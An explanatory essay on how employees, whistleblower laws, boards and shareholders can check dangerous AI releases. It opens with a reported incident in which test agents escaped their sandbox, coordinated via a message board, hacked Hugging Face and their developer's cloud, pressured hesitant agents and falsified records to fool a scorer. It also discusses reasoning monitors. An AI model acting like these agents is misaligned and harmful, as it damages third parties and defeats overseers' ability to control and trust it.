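Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and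 downloaded four private code repositories.

Most of these agents were looking for information about the program that would score their work. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the program to check for cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI was closest to the mistaken actor because it believed its sandbox would contain the agents.

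### Who knew, and when

Several people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem before the attack. The dates below come mainly from the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Training continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
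| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face found an intruder, but OpenAI had not noticed the attack | Hugging Face shut the intruder out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
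| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert and found the link | It began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public learned that OpenAI's models were involved | |

More than six weeks passed between the first observation and the attack. The information existed inside the company, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

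The attack also ended partly by chance. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those that had coordinated the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's agents then turned to the company's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

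The account of what the agents did is more reliable than the account of what staff knew. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they took no payment for the investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and reasoning, though they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that often made mistakes. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response from the investigation, and let the company remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's own reports are therefore almost the only evidence on who could have stopped the tests and why they did not.

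### Constraints that depend on a release

Nobody had proposed releasing the research model, so nobody had to approve a release, no engineer had the chance to refuse to help publish it, and customers had no product to reject. The test omitted the filters and monitoring that OpenAI applies to its public products, because its purpose was to see what the models could do without them.

OpenAI's first public statement, in July, called the model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August the company described it slightly differently, saying it was for internal research only. If a release was still possible in July, a committee might have examined the model later, but only after the agents had left the sandbox.

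The key decision, whether to resume testing on 7 July, was an ordinary operational one. The people responsible for the response could have stopped the tests, but they saw no reason to because they did not know that agents from separate tests had been working together. Someone with a veto can be unable to use it well when another team has the relevant facts.

Hugging Face was the outside constraint that worked. It detected the intrusion, shut it out and reported it to law enforcement. But a victim can only respond after an attack has begun. This attack did limited damage, but with a more capable system, or a target such as a hospital network, the same delay could allow far more. OpenAI now says that current models could cause incidents in which people lose control.

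Other developers have had similar incidents. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests dating back to April. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases vary widely in seriousness, and most may not have harmed anyone.

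Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that by September, AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their tests. This undermines Pinker's argument from engineering practice, which relies on safe testing.

### AI that refuses

AI that replaces staff who might refuse harmful instructions might also refuse some of those instructions itself, and other models can watch for signs of trouble. Kelly expected defensive AI to protect society in general, but these safeguards would work inside the developer, where the danger begins.

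Of the 533 OpenAI agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the July attack on Hugging Face, more than 90 per cent joined it. Many noted in their reasoning that the hacking was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical hesitation very rarely changed what they did. A small minority refused. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical" and took no part, and OpenAI says that others tried to stop a transfer of private data.

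Agents that hesitated sometimes gave in to pressure from other agents. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without permission, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if someone in authority had approved. The agents that refused could not stop the rest. OpenAI discovered the attack through a security alert and its contact with Hugging Face, not through a report from an agent.

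Copies of one model are also a poor substitute for a diverse staff. If 500 copies replaced the 500 people in the earlier example and all responded alike, the chance that none would refuse would rise from 0.7 per cent to 99 per cent. The agents in July did not all respond alike, but they were similar enough that nearly all joined. This similarity would help if a developer could train a model to refuse reliably, because every copy would then refuse.

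Refusal also depends on how the developer sets up the model. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for its public ChatGPT service, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the July agents behaved worse than a public product would. But the developer can remove these protections for a test or for an executive who wants an unrestricted assistant.

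AI refusals therefore constrain customers and junior staff more than they constrain the leader of the developer. A customer who meets a refusal usually has to find another model, whereas a leader can order engineers, or AI systems, to train the refusal away. An employee's conscience is harder to change. But if five people have to approve any change to a model's limits, the leader cannot get around its refusals without the consent of all five, so the approvals that Davidson and colleagues propose matter as much as training the model to refuse.

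Automated monitoring may add more protection than refusal does. OpenAI already had models that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, after studying the incident and improving its monitoring.

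Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they had, in which agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. These falsifications were small experiments, almost always meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which is what the monitors read. Monitoring would become much less useful if later models learned to disguise it.

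OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with software tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule corrects the error of 27 June, when responders traced the alert to the right agents but let the test continue. But OpenAI wrote the rule and can relax it if the pauses take too much time.

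## Staff who refuse, resign or speak out

A developer can relax any rule it has written for itself, so its rules depend on people who will insist on them. Employees who think a system is dangerous can refuse to work on it, resign, or tell outsiders what they know.

| What staff do | What they need | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold work | Knowledge of the danger, and enough people whom the company cannot quickly replace | A project, while it still needs their work |
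| Leave | Savings or another job | Very little directly, though a public resignation can alarm others |
| Tell outsiders | Evidence, legal protection, and a listener with the power to act | A release, if the listener acts in time |

### Withholding work

The best-known refusal by staff at an AI company was over Project Maven, a contract under which Google's AI helped the US military analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees signed a petition against it, and about a dozen resigned. Although fewer than one in twenty had signed, management announced that it would not renew the contract.

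The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Google pledged after the protest not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in 2025. The contract was also a tiny part of Google's revenue. A new frontier model is a developer's main product, so management would have far more to lose by giving way to staff.

In the largest collective action by AI staff in 2026, employees asked much less of their employers. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or threaten to stop work. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief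 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the letter was not a protest against management.

Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, guessed in a post that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab staff (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). If she is right, that is about twice the share at Google in 2018. Many staff evidently know enough to worry, but refusing to work is a much bigger step.

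Staff have the most leverage when nearly all of them act together, and they may use it to support their leader. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed a letter in November 2023 demanding that the board resign and reinstate Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed.

Refusing to work is also legally risky. US labour law protects strikes over pay and working conditions, but its protection is much less clear for employees who refuse to work on a product because it might harm the public.

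### Leaving

An employee who resigns stops contributing, but the company keeps the system and can usually fill the post. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, two of whom the company had reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks. The eight included both leaders of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. One of them, Jan Leike, said his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI closed the team within days and moved its work to other groups. It set up a mission alignment team later that year, then disbanded it too, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

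Departures also change the mix of views among the staff who remain. About one in twenty OpenAI employees had not signed the letter supporting Altman, but four of the eight people who left appear not to have signed it. If the people most willing to object leave first, management faces less resistance from those who stay.

Suppose again that a project has 20 essential people, each with a 1 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 18 per cent. If they gradually leave and their successors each have a 0.2 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal falls to about 4 per cent. If AI takes over more of the work, the project can manage without the people who leave even more easily.

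A resignation can have more effect if the public hears of it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, and warned on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Within about a week Amodei had called for slower development, and the leaders of several rival companies had agreed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) attributed the pressure on Congress partly to the resignation and partly to these calls. But President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax, and the House had only a week left before its election break.

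Coxon helped change the debate, though his influence is hard to separate from that of the attack. His resignation did not directly stop any system.

### How long a secret lasts

Even one person telling outsiders can matter, so a large team might be a safeguard simply because somebody will talk. The physicist David Robert Grimes modelled this in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), mainly to show that thousands of people could not have hidden a faked moon landing or a cure for cancer.

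He assumed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, either deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them leaks it in a year is:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes then treated φ as the average number of leaks per year. That gives the chance, L, that the secret has come out after t years:

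L = 1 − exp(−tφ)

Grimes (2016), *Correction*, changed the second formula for cases in which N varies, replacing tφ with the total of φ over the period, L = 1 − exp(−∫φ dt). In the original formula, the chance that a secret had ever come out could fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. The correction makes no difference when N stays constant.

He estimated p from three secrets that did come out. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, which gives a minimum for p.

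| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Minimum p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

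OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026. If all of them knew a secret and each had the highest of these chances of exposing it, the chance of it coming out within a year would be about 49 per cent (φ ≈ 0.67, so L = 1 − exp(−0.67)). With the lowest chance per person, it would be about 2 per cent. If only 50 people knew, the figures would be about 1.2 per cent and 0.02 per cent.

These results are very uncertain. All three secrets came out, and unexposed secrets would presumably give a lower p. Grimes accepted that this might bias his estimates upwards, but thought his other cautious assumptions more than offset it. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for well over a decade, suggests that p can be very low when the state punishes leaks severely.

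However, the way he counted people pushes his estimates down. He used the size of whole organisations, although most of the 30,000 people at the National Security Agency probably knew nothing about PRISM. The FBI figure covers the forensic staff, but only 28 people specialised in the discredited hair analysis. If only those 28 knew, p would be at least 0.0044, about eighteen times his estimate, and a group of 50 would have about an 18 per cent chance of exposure within a year, instead of 1.2 per cent.

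Grimes also used φ, which is a probability, as a rate. Rates can exceed 1 but φ cannot, so his formula never gives more than a 63 per cent chance of exposure in the first year, even if millions of people know. This makes little difference when N times p is small. But for 4,500 people and the highest p, the formula gives 49 per cent, while the chance that at least one person leaks within a year is φ itself, 67 per cent.

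The choice of time unit changes the answer. In the 2016 paper, 714,000 drug company employees had a 95 per cent chance of exposing a secret within 3.17 years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used almost the same value for p, the chance that one person exposes the secret, but applied it per week instead of per year. About 887,000 drug company employees then had a 95 per cent chance of exposing a secret within 45 weeks. Most of the difference comes from the change of unit, not from the extra people.

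The model is more useful for comparing groups than for predicting how long a secret will last. When N times p is small, cutting the number of people who know to a tenth also cuts the chance of exposure to about a tenth. A developer that tells only 50 people about a dangerous test result is much more likely to keep it secret than one that tells everybody.

The secret also has to come out before the release. If those 50 people learn of a danger three months ahead, the chance that at least one of them exposes it in time is about 0.3 per cent using Grimes's highest p, and about 5 per cent using the estimate based on the 28 analysts.

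### Warnings that management ignored

Grimes models exposure, which may come too late to prevent harm or may not change anything. Frederic Whitehurst, who eventually exposed the FBI tests, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, but they ignored him. Grimes counts the case as a secret that came out after six years, but courts relied on bad evidence in the meantime.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported a similar case at OpenAI in 2026. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

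The reporters saw some of the messages, so there is good evidence that the warnings existed. The claim that nothing changed comes from the unnamed employees. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised a need to move faster.

The emails show that some executives had received a general warning about monitoring. Acting on it might well have helped, since OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alert before the breach.

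The public learned of the emails on 29 September, more than two months after the attack. OpenAI had apparently not told Congress about them either. In October, twenty House Democrats wrote that the company had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

Management sometimes listens to staff warnings. Frenkel and colleagues also reported that in late September OpenAI decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. By then the company had suffered the Hugging Face attack and a further containment failure, and politicians and journalists were watching it closely. Two decisions are not much evidence, but they suggest that executives give staff warnings more weight when they already have other reasons to be cautious.

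In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Infobae relays that some thought the problems had a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources are anonymous, and the report does not establish how many employees hold each view.

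Neither company promised to stop releasing models. Anthropic said it was willing to slow down or hold back a model even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases.

Axios also described a compromise under discussion, in which the companies would keep future frontier models for internal use. That would satisfy employees who object only to a public release, but the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

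### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can lose their jobs for speaking to outsiders, even when they deny having revealed anything confidential. According to Common Dreams, the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over information they allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. The researchers were Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. A longer Journal article, which appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives both sides' accounts.

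Three OpenAI employees had raised concerns about new model designs that could make AI more capable but harder to understand or control. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. A week later the company dismissed all three.

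OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints, it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not explain what the breach was.

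The researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for the Hugging Face investigation, said the company told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, although she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier. Greenblatt denied being The Information's source.

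Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Remaining employees may not know either. If they do not know what their colleagues did wrong, the safest course is to avoid outside researchers. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were already afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying this, though such fear would be natural whether or not the dismissals were justified.

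### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous AI system may be legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Lawmakers have since tried to extend protection to such reports.

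| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues who can act on the problem |
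| EU whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Current and former staff, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failures to deal with a specific danger | Managers, the Justice Department or Congress |

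The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 is narrower than campaigners wanted. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments restricted who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a danger by accident may not qualify, although California's general law still protects her if she reports illegal conduct. SB 53 also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. However, it requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally.

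The European rules protect more people and sometimes allow them to go public, for instance if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But most staff of the leading American developers do not work in the EU. The AI Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear that an employee could use these rules to report a model used only for internal research.

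Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill may then have a better chance, because Democrats will control both chambers and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe them as eager to investigate technology companies.

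The bill would let an employee who suffered retaliation get her job back and twice her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. She would still have to win her case, and a company can often give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

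Neither California's law nor the federal bill appears to protect employees who take their concerns to a private research group such as METR. Such groups often understand the evidence better than a prosecutor or a member of Congress, but an employee who wants legal protection has to go to officials first.

### Money and secrecy

Many employees also stand to lose things that no court would restore. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported its terms. Few people would take that risk, and those who sign such a promise may not be free to say so.

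Share ownership does not always keep people quiet. Staff at a private company may need its cooperation to sell their shares, which gives management leverage over them. Once the shares trade publicly and any restrictions on selling have ended, employees can sell them and afford to leave. Anthropic's public offering could therefore make its staff more independent, although those who keep their shares will lose money if a public warning lowers the price.

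Confidentiality agreements can deter people from speaking even when the law would allow it. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley argues in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI staff from going to the federal government. An employee may not know whether a court would enforce a clause, and finding out could be expensive.

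Companies can also divide the work so that few employees see enough to recognise a danger. One team might know that a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, another that the model cheats in tests, and a third when it is due for release. Each fact alone might seem manageable. Similarly, separate teams at OpenAI saw different signs of trouble before the July attack. Companies have good reason to restrict such information, because a rival or foreign government can steal it more easily when more people have it.

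A company's most valuable secrets may also be the best evidence of danger. Balesni's concern about unreadable reasoning depended on how future models would work, which is what OpenAI most wants to hide from competitors. An employee who described a future model's design to an outside expert could be both giving a justified warning and revealing a trade secret.

Developers could reduce this conflict by giving trusted outsiders access, so that staff do not have to choose between staying silent and leaking. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, and OpenAI said it had run a trial with researchers from METR and Redwood, according to Hindustan Times. But Anthropic told its employees not to share model architectures with METR, and METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings that METR could publish.

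## Boards, shareholders and the decision to release

Employees can warn against a release and outside evaluators can criticise it, but a few managers and directors make the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a safety framework, a document that sets out which safeguards are needed for which test results. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, but each company still chooses its own thresholds and can change them.

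### From test results to a release

A release decision starts with tests. Staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, measure whether a new model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into protected computers. Testers can report a bad result and ask for more time, but their managers can decide that the test was flawed or that the result is acceptable.

The company then compares the results with the thresholds in its framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a Critical model could create new ones. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too.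 The company can therefore still release a model that crosses a threshold, but somebody there has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes that judgement first and recommends a decision. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, can reject the recommendation. A Safety and Security Committee of directors can overrule him. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that this committee could halt a release even when the framework would allow it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so some of these details may change.

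Anthropic has given the main judgement to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that co-founder Jared Kaplan took in 2024. Since February 2026 it has also committed to publishing risk reports that explain why it is continuing to develop and release its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, must approve a report if the decision relies partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already create. Anthropic can report that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still go ahead.

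| Step | Who can stop the release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | nobody, though testers can ask for a delay | their managers |
| Framework threshold | whoever judges that the safeguards fall short | the chief executive, or a board that amends the framework |
| Internal committee | nobody at OpenAI, where the committee only advises | the chief executive |
| Chief executive | the chief executive | the board |
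| Board | a majority of directors, or OpenAI's safety committee | whoever elects the directors |

A board can veto a release only if it hears about it in time. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, later said the board had learned of the launch from Twitter.

The last row matters most when the chief executive and the board disagree. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also has enough votes to elect its directors. In 2025 he held about 61 per cent of the votes with about 13 per cent of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The directors could order him to stop a release, but he could then replace them. In September 2026 he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Nobody else at the company could have sustained that delay against his opposition.

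The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints OpenAI's directors. When the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation's board and the company's board had nearly the same members, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, so the Foundation is a weaker check on the company than its legal powers suggest. The agreement with the attorneys general may not last. OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public in 2027. If the company's structure makes the sale difficult, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement.

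### The trust and the founders at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement is more elaborate, and its share listing in November 2026 made the details public. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

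Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how it divides the votes:

| Who holds the votes | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one special share | the election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| Seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Public shareholders | the other 49.9 per cent |
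| Employees other than the founders | a few specified matters |

Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to vote their special share, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

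The trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it wrote that the trust could, for example, ensure that the company's leaders had reason to evaluate models carefully instead of putting speed to market above everything else. But the trustees can influence a release only indirectly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. The registration statement also denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If Dario Amodei wanted to release a model and the trustees did not, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected to order him to stop, or replace them with directors who would.

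This could take longer than the release. The trustees are now more likely to get some warning, because in April 2026 Anthropic committed to briefing them regularly and allowed them to request an outside review of its risk reports.

Shortly before the listing, the trust had the right to choose four of the board's seven directors, but one of those four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie, so the trust's directors could not have stopped a release over his objection unless the sixth director, whom investors had elected, joined them. The trustees could have changed this by filling the empty seat, which a director had left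 in May.

The trustees' expertise also affects how well they could judge a release. Lichtenberg reported that the four trustees at the time of the filing were the head of a global health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance but not for AI safety. This may be a little harsh, since trustees can hire experts, and people with established careers elsewhere may find it easier to oppose the company. But they would probably depend on Anthropic's own staff to explain a worrying test result.

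According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee has two members: the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former official in the Trump White House. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to make those nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls.

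Other people can also override the trust. In 2023 a large enough majority of shareholders could do so, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. If he is right, the trust can block a release only while at least one of those groups accepts its decision.

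### What shareholders know and what they can do

Shareholders can elect directors, sue the company or sell their shares. At Anthropic and Meta, the right to elect directors gives outside shareholders very little power. Anthropic told investors that holders of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. At Meta, outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed ending Zuckerberg's extra votes. Most of the votes other than his have supported the change, but he has enough to defeat it.

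Lawsuits can punish directors who neglect safety, though usually after the harm. In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that had killed 346 people. The shareholders argued that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. The case gives directors a good reason to set up a safety committee and keep records of its meetings, but a board can do both and still approve a dangerous release.

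Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. People who own no shares cannot, even if a release endangers them. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, so almost any pension fund could qualify. Winning would be much harder, because directors meet the duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that some sensible person might approve. The same loose standard would make it hard for shareholders to show that directors acted unlawfully by delaying a release for safety.

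Shareholders usually know too little before a release to use any of these powers in time. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists 93 pages of risk factors and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

These warnings concern the technology in general, so an investor could not learn from them whether the next model had passed its tests. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. General warnings can also protect the company, because a shareholder who sues after a disaster will find it harder to claim that Anthropic hid the danger.

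Developers typically publish a model's test results on the day they release it. Securities rules also limit what important information a listed company can give favoured investors before it tells the public. Most shareholders therefore learn about a particular danger at the same time as customers.

### Lost value against the cost of delay

The warning about catastrophic risk did not stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares. The company priced them at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that it had first offered, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*). The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17 per cent, while the Nasdaq fell by more than 2 per cent. One day's trading is weak evidence of what investors believe about the danger, which they had known about for years.

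Share prices may also reflect catastrophic risk poorly. If an AI system killed everyone, every investment would be worthless, so that risk gives investors no financial reason to prefer a safer company's shares. In a smaller disaster, shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, even if the damage is greater.

Suppose a company is worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at the close of its first day of trading, and a release would either add $100 billion to that value or cause $10 trillion of damage and bankrupt the company. Shareholders gain on average if the chance of disaster is below about 5.4 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance, other people bear about $400 billion of expected damage, even if the victims eventually receive everything the company owned.

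Fear of liability is a stronger deterrent when the company could afford to pay for the harm. If courts held Anthropic responsible for a fault that caused $20 billion of damage, its shareholders would bear most of the cost. The founders would lose money too. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each holds more than 240 million shares, worth about $23 billion at the first close, though Lichtenberg reports that they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings.

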